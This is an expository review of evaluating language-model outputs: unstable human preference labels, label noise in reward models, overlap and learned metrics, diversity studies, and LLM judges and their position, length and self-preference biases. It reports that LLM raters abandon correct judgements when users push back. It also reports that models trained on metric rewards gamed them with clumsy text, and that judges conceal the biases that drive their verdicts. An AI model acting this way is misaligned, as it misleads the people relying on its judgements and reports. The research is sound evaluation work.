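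Participants who did not object to a swap may still have had reasons for their first choice. They did not see the two answers together again, and some may have trusted the page over their memory, or noticed the swap and said nothing. In 34.5% of cases, the justification described the answer the participant had originally chosen. Another 21% described the substitute, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. The swap also came after the original choice, which is what an ordinary project would use as training data. A direct test of stability would show people the same pair again on another day, which Wu leaves for future work. More worryingly, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, close to chance.

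Wu also tested fifteen language models as possible replacements for human raters. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice, and was then calmly thanked for preferring the other answer. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. The model's first reply was still in the conversation, so it could have checked which answer it had chosen. When that reply gave only the choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

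Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message reported the model's choice correctly but claimed that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median switching rate was 91.4%.

Asking people the same question more than once can show whether their judgements are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues borrow two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. The political scientist Philip Converse described these in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions had little connection with their answers to the same questions at another time. A constructed preference is a judgement someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. It partly reflects what the person cares about, but may change with the wording or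 the occasion.

Their diagnostics test the same judgement in different ways, by repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of two answers, or asking about related items. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where they thought nobody could plausibly hold a stable preference about such a reply, and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected cases for inconsistency, the counts don't show how common inconsistency is.

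The rewording test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts in it made the same request in different words. On these, 70.8% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. Both datasets use ratings on a scale, which can drift in ways that a side-by-side choice can't, so the figures don't apply directly to preference pairs.

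Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure for the filtering that flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels. For each annotator, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance in random sets of that annotator's ratings. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did, so errors of this kind would not cancel out.

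But an annotator who distinguishes mild from severe prompts within a theme also gets a higher ratio than one who rates them all alike, so filtering may remove discerning annotators along with erratic ones. In a separate simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Some flips may therefore result from changing which annotators are counted, regardless of their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains the inconsistencies, because annotators who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

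### What unreliable labels do to a reward model

Wu's third experiment measured how much damage wrong labels would do. Wu trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs, after randomly reversing 0% to 50% of the labels. The test pairs kept their original labels.

With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The drop was 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where accuracy was no better than chance. The average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner, halving when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss moderate corruption of the labels.

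The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. If 30% of labels are then reversed, A appears as the winner in

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of comparisons. The best-fitting score difference falls from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.66/0.34), or 0.66, but A still scores higher. Random reversals shrink every difference without changing which answer is ahead, until they reach 50% and nothing is left. With unlimited data, accuracy would therefore hold up to that point. With limited data the noise also puts some pairs in the wrong order, which explains the smaller losses at lower rates.

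Shrinkage alone does not harm best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, it makes the KL penalty larger relative to the reward, but a developer could compensate by lowering β. Wrong orderings are harder to fix. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to select the best answers, and scored the selected answers with an uncorrupted reward model. The gain over random selection was 0.335 with clean labels, fell as corruption increased, and was effectively zero at 50% corruption.

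That last result was inevitable, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. This reward model's scores still rose as N grew, as a random scorer's would. But they were not quite random, since longer answers tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.39).

Errors on close pairs appeared more harmful than random ones. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Wu argues that preferences are most likely to be unstable on close pairs. But raters who can't decide would guess, which would reverse only about half of those labels. The swap experiment also doesn't show how many real labels are wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how much label errors weaken the reward signal in an actual dataset.

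### Changing how ratings are collected

One response is to use more skilled or more careful raters. The best evidence for this comes from Hosking and colleagues, who found factual errors in 20.3% of ordinary answers when they checked the answers themselves, while crowdworkers found them in 4.3%. But they differed from the crowdworkers in motivation and familiarity with the task as well as in skill. Wen and colleagues gave their raters practice and dropped the weakest, keeping 35 of 45 for questions and 10 of 20 for programs, yet the language model's training still misled those who remained. They did not compare raters of different ability. Expertise should help most with checking facts, and less with disagreements like the one among the three psychiatrists.

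More time might help too, but none of these experiments varied the time limit on the same task. Wen's reward model for arguments learned from people who judged without a time limit, but the policy trained on it still misled raters who had three minutes. It is unknown whether raters without a time limit would have caught the errors in the final evaluation.

Giving raters tools has had mixed results. Raters who could run code approved a smaller share of wrong answers than those reading arguments, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to the tool. Even with the tool, training the model raised that share by 18 points. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, yet the workers missed most of the errors. Pay may be part of the reason, since checking a pair for errors earned £0.60, which pays for less than three minutes at the median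 rate of about £13 an hour.

Raters could also get help from another language model, which might criticise an answer, write tests, break a task into parts or argue the other side. Wen and colleagues discussed these proposals in 2024 but did not try them, and noted that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Wu's results suggest a risk that the assistant will simply agree with a rater who tells it which answer they prefer.

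Written criteria change what raters reward. Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores from people who had first checked for specific errors with scores from people who had not. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error. Raters can still miss errors when they have criteria, though, and the workers who overlooked false claims in assertive answers had a checklist. Sharma and colleagues gave a reward model a similar kind of guidance by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-N selection with this version produced more truthful answers than selection with the original.

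Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking annotators' consistency by making 5% to 8% of each person's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add only $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to spot someone answering at random but too few for fine distinctions. If an annotator gives the same judgement again on 15 of 20 repeated items, the 95% interval for their consistency runs from roughly 55% to 90%. They did not test whether filtering or weighting annotators by their consistency produces a better reward model. Repeats also can't detect a stable misunderstanding, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "reassuring".

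## Scores computed from the text: overlap, learned metrics and diversity

Developers can also score text without asking anyone for a preference. A formula that compares a summary with one written in advance takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. No rater is that consistent, but the formula may still be a poor measure of quality.

### Counting shared words

The oldest formulas need a reference, a text someone has written as an example of a good output. BLEU, introduced for machine translation in 2002, and ROUGE, introduced for summaries in 2004, count the n-grams (sequences of n words) that an output shares with the reference. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It combines the results for n = 1 to 4 and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE originally measured recall, the share of the reference's n-grams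 that the output contains.

Suppose the reference summary of a news story is "The court rejected the appeal on Monday."

| Summary | Shared words (ROUGE-1) | Shared word pairs (ROUGE-2) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court accepted the appeal on Monday. | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.49 |
| On Monday, judges turned down the challenge. | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 |

The first summary reports the opposite of what happened and the second is accurate, yet the first gets twice the ROUGE-1 score. BLEU gives the second summary zero because it multiplies the four precisions and the summary shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set, which avoids most zeros but still gives higher scores to outputs that repeat the reference's wording.

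### Metrics with a language model inside

BERTScore, from 2019, measures how similar words are instead of requiring exact matches. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context. BERTScore pairs each word of the output with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities. The true summary now gets credit for "judges" and "challenge". But words with opposite meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, so "accepted" may also score as close to "rejected". The false summary matches the reference everywhere else, so it may still score high.

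BLEURT and COMET are pretrained language models further trained to predict the scores that people gave to translations or other texts. Reward models are trained in nearly the same way, but the ratings used for these metrics usually concern one task, and the metric usually has a reference to compare with. COMET also reads the sentence being translated, and a variant called CometKiwi works without a reference. According to Gehrmann, metrics that work without references have improved a great deal but still do worse than those that use them.

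Factual-consistency checks compare an output with its source. One kind uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Another kind generates questions from a summary and tests whether they have the same answers in the source. Either could catch the false report about the court. But a summary would pass if it only copied one trivial sentence from the article or if it repeated the article's mistakes.

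How good a metric needs to be depends on its use. Gehrmann distinguishes system-level performance (ranking whole systems correctly) from segment-level performance (ranking individual outputs correctly). Random errors partly cancel in an average over a thousand texts, so a metric can rank two systems correctly while often ranking pairs of individual outputs incorrectly. Segment-level performance matters when the metric supplies the training signal, because training uses the individual scores.

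### What happened when metrics became rewards

Several years before InstructGPT, researchers were already training models on metric scores for translation, image captioning and summarisation. Ordinary training gives a model the correct preceding words at every step, but in use the model continues from its own words, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Reinforcement learning trained the model on its own complete outputs, and it let researchers optimise the metric they would later report.

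Gehrmann recounts that rewards based on word overlap led models to write clumsy text that scored well. Some teams mixed the reward with ordinary imitation training or added further rewards by hand. Later metrics that compared meaning greatly reduced the problem, because a model could no longer score well just by using relevant words.

In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) found that even rewards that sounded sensible could fail. Their model, small by current standards, read a passage with a marked answer and wrote a question to fit that answer. For fluency, they rewarded questions to which a separate language model assigned high probability. For relevance, they rewarded questions that a question-answering system could answer correctly from the passage. They also tried a discriminator, a model that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote the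 question.

Training on the first two rewards together improved both scores. Three workers then rated 300 questions from 1 to 5.

| Questions from | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reward training | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Model trained on fluency and answering rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Model trained on these plus the discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| People | 4.67 | 4.72 |

The outputs show how the scores rose. For a passage about the founders of Methodism, the model trained only on the answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?", which is ungrammatical but points the answering system to the right place in the text. The model trained only on the fluency reward kept repeating "according to the writings of the church 's founders".

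Across all the rated questions, the answering score correlated with relevance at 0.44, and the language-model score correlated with fluency at 0.36. Both scores identified the worst questions fairly well but didn't separate the mediocre from the good. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggested using them to filter finished questions. A filter only has to discard bad questions that the model already writes, whereas training on the scores also pushes the model toward new kinds of bad question that score well.

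BLEU was not used as a reward in these experiments, and it fell in every case. By tracking a metric kept out of training, the researchers would have seen that something had changed, although BLEU would probably have fallen somewhat anyway once the model stopped imitating the reference questions so closely.

### Metrics and reward models as one kind of object

If metrics and reward models do the same job, as Gehrmann argues, each field should be able to learn from the other. Yet in his sample of papers, fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the two fields. He ran two experiments to show what researchers might be missing.

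The first used a multilingual reward-model benchmark whose task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the harder pairs. He compared it with the two best language models in the benchmark's results, including Aya Expanse, which is nearly 60 times larger.

| Accuracy (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
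|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi scored highest on translations into Chinese, came within a point of the best on translations into German, and trailed by 12 and 18 points on translations into English. Its average is 68%, compared with about 72% for each of the others. The scores are whole numbers, which would fit a test of 100 pairs per direction. At that size, its six-point lead in Chinese could be chance. The result still shows that a small, specialised and fairly old metric belongs in such a comparison, and the original benchmark did not include one.

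In the second experiment, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other language models judged attribution, meaning whether news articles supported everything in their summaries. A model trained for this task on human labels reached a correlation of 0.59 with those labels, while the prompted language models reached between 0.42 and 0.50. The trained model had an advantage because its training examples came from the same annotation project, so it could learn that project's labelling habits as well as the task. Other researchers have found prompted judges ahead in similar tests, and Gehrmann concludes only that it is unclear whether they have caught up with trained models. The prompted models did beat a strong NLI model, so they may still be the better choice when there is no labelled data for the task.

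The equivalence has limits. ROUGE can't score an answer to a new prompt until someone writes a reference, while a reward model has to score whatever the policy produces. Reward models also cover many tasks at once. Some of what they score depends on a company's own rules, such as which requests to refuse, whereas a metric for translation quality should mean the same thing in every laboratory.

Gehrmann also opposes merging the two fields. Goodhart's law applies to both, so developers need separate scores for training and testing.

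### Measuring variety

All of these scores, like a win rate, evaluate answers one or two at a time. A model that tells the same excellent joke whenever anyone asks for one could win every comparison against a model with a hundred fairly good jokes. An evaluator has to look at many answers together to detect the repetition.

The simplest measure of diversity divides the number of distinct n-grams in a set of outputs by the total number. The metaphors "time is a river", "time is a thief" and "time is a judge" contain 12 words, of which 6 are distinct, so they score 0.5 when counting single words. "Time is a river", "hours flow like water" and "moments drift downstream together" score 1.0 because all 12 words are distinct, although the three share one idea. Embedding measures, usually one minus the average similarity between outputs, are meant to detect ideas repeated in different words, but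 they have other problems.

Measured variety also depends on which outputs the evaluator compares. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes per-input diversity, among many answers to one prompt, from cross-input diversity, among answers to different prompts. A model that gives each prompt its own fixed answer has no per-input diversity but may still have plenty of cross-input diversity. Opening every reply with the same compliment reduces both.

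Kirk's team compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF in 7-billion-parameter models, on summarisation and instruction following. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured distinct n-grams (adjusted for length), embedding similarity, and how often an NLI model classified sentences from different answers as contradicting or implying one another. RLHF substantially reduced variety among answers to the same prompt. Across prompts, the reduction was smaller and appeared on only some of the measures. The RLHF models also performed better, including on kinds of prompt they had not trained on, with GPT-4 used in place of human raters.

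The training objective is one reason to expect this. Its ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, and their scores differ by 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 55% of raters then prefer the higher-scoring answer. The ideal policy makes that answer e^4, or about 55, times as probable as the other, so it appears 98% of the time. Training usually stops short of the ideal policy but moves the model toward it.

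Other stages of training may also affect variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured variety after each stage and found that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on a model's next-token predictions and on its finished outputs.

### The dispute over the "hivemind"

Kirk's models were small research models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the answers of more than 70 language models were, including commercial ones. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests, adapted from real conversations, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto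 for a page about success and wealth.

Jiang and colleagues did not test whether preference training was the cause, but they did test whether reward models could identify answers of about equal quality, using 25 human ratings for each answer. Reward-model scores correlated less with people's average ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. If a reward model gives different scores to answers that people value equally, training will favour one of them anyway. But part of the drop in correlation is a statistical effect that any imperfect scorer would show, because there is little real difference to predict among answers of nearly equal quality.

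The similarity figures are hard to interpret without knowing how alike good answers to one prompt ought to be. Jiang's team gave a reference point of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random, which mostly respond to different prompts, and described it as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. For a stricter reference point, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used answers that Jiang's team had shared to compare pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so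 some sameness remains even by the stricter comparison.

Labeling the ideas shows the concentration more directly. Schaeffer's team asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of these responses and in 90.2% of the responses from Jiang's team. However, of the 12 topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied responses.

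People have also long used rivers as a metaphor for time, and neither team knows how often people would choose them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not use it because they suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. Without human answers, neither team can distinguish a model that copies people's habits from one that has lost variety in training.

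Their attempt to increase variety shows how much the choice of measure matters. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one embedding-based measure of variety across the pool. The most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which discounts rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. More responses were also impossible to classify, and nobody tested the quality of the responses.

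### When lost variety is a cost

On an arithmetic question, losing variety may just mean losing wrong answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) proposes that preference training has a similar effect on open questions, removing mostly low-quality information. It also suggests that single answers may come to contain variety that was previously spread across many answers. Suppose a model is asked about a four-day working week. Before preference training, it gives one argument per answer and a different one each time. After training, it might give five arguments in every answer. Variety across answers would then be lower, although each reader would see more arguments.

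Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tested the effect of counting only acceptable outputs. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if their results matched on every test input. The simplest version of their measure is the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32.

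Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models produced more duplicates among their valid programs than supervised models did, but scored higher overall because so many more of their programs were valid. Suppose each model writes 32 programs. The supervised model writes 10 valid programs, 9 of them distinct, and the preference-trained model writes 28, 16 of them distinct. The share of programs that are both valid and distinct is then 28% for the supervised model and 50% for the preference-trained one.

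They reported a similar result for stories, but the evidence is weaker because a language model judged both quality and similarity. The measure multiplies the difference between two stories by both of their quality scores. If both quality scores rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and the difference halves from 0.6 to 0.3, the product still rises from 0.15 to about 0.19. If the judge is biased towards the polished style that preference training produces, that bias would therefore raise the measured diversity.

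Variety helps when a model is still searching for an answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied reinforcement learning with checkable answers instead of preferences. Training reduced the number of different answers models tried, especially on questions they had not yet solved. If a model has a 5% chance of finding the right answer on each attempt, at least one of 32 attempts will succeed 81% of the time. If training concentrates its attempts elsewhere and the chance per attempt falls to 0.5%, that figure drops to 15%.

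Variety also matters when researchers use a model to simulate a population. A simulated survey with too little variety would understate how much people disagree, even if each answer were sensible. To add variety, researchers sometimes sample more randomly or give the model different demographic details. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* examines both techniques and reports that aligned models lose conceptual diversity.

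The loss is harder to measure when it affects people collectively. A thousand couples might each prefer the model's wedding speech to one they could write themselves, yet guests might hear much the same speech at every wedding. Each couple's choice would still count as a win for the model. Measuring the loss would require comparing the whole set of speeches with a set that people wrote without help. Both hivemind studies lack this kind of human baseline.

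## Language models as judges

A language model can also replace the rater by reading two answers to a prompt and picking the better one. Such a judge needs no reference text and is cheap enough to run on every new version of a model. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of this method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They reasoned that models such as GPT-4 would tend to choose as people do because they had often learned from human preferences.

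### From prompts to a score

The research group behind Chatbot Arena followed the usual steps to build Arena-Hard, a 2024 benchmark described in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The group took 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into the site and sorted them into more than 4,000 topics. It used a language model to check prompts against seven criteria, such as whether they asked for something specific and whether they required problem-solving. The group then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500.

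An older model, GPT-4-0314, wrote a baseline answer to every prompt, and each system under test answers the same prompts. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is instructed to write its own answer first, then compare the other two and choose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It sees each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, so a full evaluation produces 1,000 verdicts. A full evaluation cost about $25 in 2024.

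The group turns verdicts into scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons of all systems, counting big wins more heavily than small ones. It then converts each system's estimated strength into a predicted win rate against the baseline. Repeating the fit on 100 resampled datasets gives a margin of error. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.6, with a 95% interval of 80.8 to 84.2.

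MT-Bench, which Zheng's team released in 2023, has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up request. The judge either grades one answer or compares two, and in comparisons a system wins only if the judge picks its answer in both orders. In the team's tests on mathematics, GPT-4 as judge accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it was shown a correct solution.

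AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo both to write the baseline answers and to judge. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

### Current practice and rubric grading

A strong model of 2026 would probably beat GPT-4-0314 so often that the score could no longer separate good systems. Researchers still use the older benchmarks as test material. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses 400 pairs with human verdicts from MT-Bench. It describes judging by language models as the dominant way of evaluating their output. Some newer judges carry out explicit checks before they give a verdict, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys these systems.

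Evaluators also use rubrics, checklists of what an answer should contain or avoid. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. According to the news site TechRound, there are 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty. GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets each one. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the score is the total for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible.

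Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −8 for recommending an unsafe medicine. An answer that gives the emergency advice but also recommends the medicine earns 2 of 15 possible points, or 13%. In a side-by-side comparison, that answer might still beat a vaguer one. The rubric sets a fixed penalty for the dangerous advice, and the score doesn't depend on the quality of another answer.

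A rubric covers only the faults its writers foresaw, and the judge still has to notice them. An average score can also hide rare failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that performance on HealthBench was a third lower in the worst case.

### Agreement on pairs and on rankings

One way to validate a judge is to compare its verdicts with people's on the same pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Soumik tested five newer judges with several methods for reducing bias, and the best combination reached 71.0%. Soumik counted "tie" as a third verdict that had to match exactly, so the lower figure doesn't show that judges have become worse. The study's chance-corrected figure implies that chance agreement was about 36%, which puts the best combination a little over halfway from chance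 to perfect agreement.

The other way is to check whether the judge ranks whole systems in the same order as people do. Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 leading models correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's votes. Yet *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of difficult pairs with a clear right answer, found that GPT-4o, judging with the Arena-Hard instructions, picked the right answer only 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

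Both results can hold because, as with text metrics, errors on individual pairs partly cancel in an average. Suppose one system gives the better answer on 70% of prompts, and a judge is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is better. The better system then wins

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

of verdicts. With 100 independent prompts, it comes out ahead about 79% of the time, and with 1,000 prompts more than 99% of the time. The cancelling depends on the judge being equally accurate for both systems.

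Rank correlation is easier to achieve when the systems differ widely. A version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena across 38 models, but 0.91 across the 20 leading models that LMSYS compared. Rank correlation also ignores margins of error. LMSYS proposed a stricter measure that uses only pairs of models that Chatbot Arena's votes clearly separate. A benchmark gains a point for each pair it clearly ranks in the same order as the votes, loses a point for each pair it clearly ranks in the opposite order, and gets zero for each pair it can't separate. MT-Bench's rank correlation was 0.91, but its average on this measure was 26%, compared with 89% for Arena-Hard. MT-Bench could separate less than a quarter of all model pairs, so its low score mostly reflects uncertainty rather than wrong rankings.

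None of these figures has an agreed pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) notes that researchers had no standard procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, and proposes a statistical test for this.

### Position and length

In 2023, Zheng's team gave judges pairs of very similar answers, both from GPT-3.5, and then reversed the order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 on 24%, mostly because they favoured whichever answer came first. Soumik reports that this bias is now negligible. In a test with identical answers, the rates at which judges picked the first and the second differed by at most 4 percentage points.

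But that test may be too easy, because the judges of 2023 also called identical answers a tie and failed only when the answers differed slightly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used 500 pairs in which people had found one answer better. They showed the better answer first, then moved it to second place. The share of correct verdicts that became wrong was 8% for DeepSeek-R1, 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25% for Kimi-K2 and 46% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Position bias persists in some fairly recent judges. Judging each pair in both orders stops the bias from helping one system but doubles the cost.

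Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may really be better. Soumik paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that should have earned no extra credit. The table gives the share of verdicts favoring the longer version minus the share favoring the shorter one. The last column gives the share favoring answers with Markdown headings and lists minus the share favoring plain prose with the same content.

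| Judge | Longer minus shorter | Markdown minus plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |

Claude's slight preference for short answers could be chance, since there were only 50 length pairs. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the shorter version had lost real content. The formatting preference doesn't seem to match what people want. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

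Reading a judge's reasons may not reveal such biases, although Zheng's team had listed explanations among the advantages of using a language model. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false labels dating one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. When they swapped the labels on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, the rate at which GPT-4o picked the first answer changed by 30 percentage points, but the model never mentioned the dates in its written reasons.

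### Controlling for length by regression

On AlpacaEval, developers could raise their models' scores by making the models wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared new answers from the baseline model with its standard ones. The model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be as detailed as possible.

To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

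P(judge picks m) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh((L_m − L_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x].

The first term is the general difference in quality between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second term, L is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from added length. The third term accounts for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. After fitting the regression, the team sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

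Suppose the quality term is 0.2, φ is 0.6, and the prompt term is zero. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46, and the predicted win rate is 66%. Removing the length term lowers the predicted win rate to logistic(0.2), or 55%.

A developer could game the correction by cutting short the answers to prompts that the model handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the poor results to length. Dubois and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute such failures to the quality term first.

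The correction narrowed the range for the baseline model from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). One GPT-4 version that gives short answers moved up 20 places.

The method assumes that extra length has no value in itself, so a model that learns to include a necessary warning may lose some of the credit for it, as with Stiennon's adjustment for summaries. The regression also assumes that, for a particular model, a given length difference has the same effect on every prompt. The effect probably differs between a request for the name of a capital city and a request for a business plan.

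Some of the length effect remains after the correction. Asking Claude 2.1 for detailed instead of concise answers still raised its adjusted win rate from 18.2% to 30.3%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), another model's adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. Researchers have also obtained high scores on benchmarks of this kind by giving the same answer to every prompt.

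### Self-preference and real quality

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Zheng's team found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. The team considered this too little evidence to establish self-preference.

Changing the judge also doesn't settle whether judges favor related models. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus on Arena-Hard, three Claude models gained between 11 and 17 points, but Yi-34B, an unrelated model, gained 23.5. Claude was more lenient and seldom called one answer much better than another, which would raise the scores of many systems that had done poorly against the baseline.

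Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the team treated answers with scores within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good. Each model compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, once in each order. The team counted how often the model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

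| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose a given third-party answer in both orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

The third-party figures are below 50% because a verdict counts for neither answer if it changes when the answers are swapped. With a figure of 10.5%, DeepSeek-R1 probably changed about four in five of its verdicts on these close pairs, so position still matters when quality is nearly equal.

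Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The average difference across all twenty was less than two points. Having the judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

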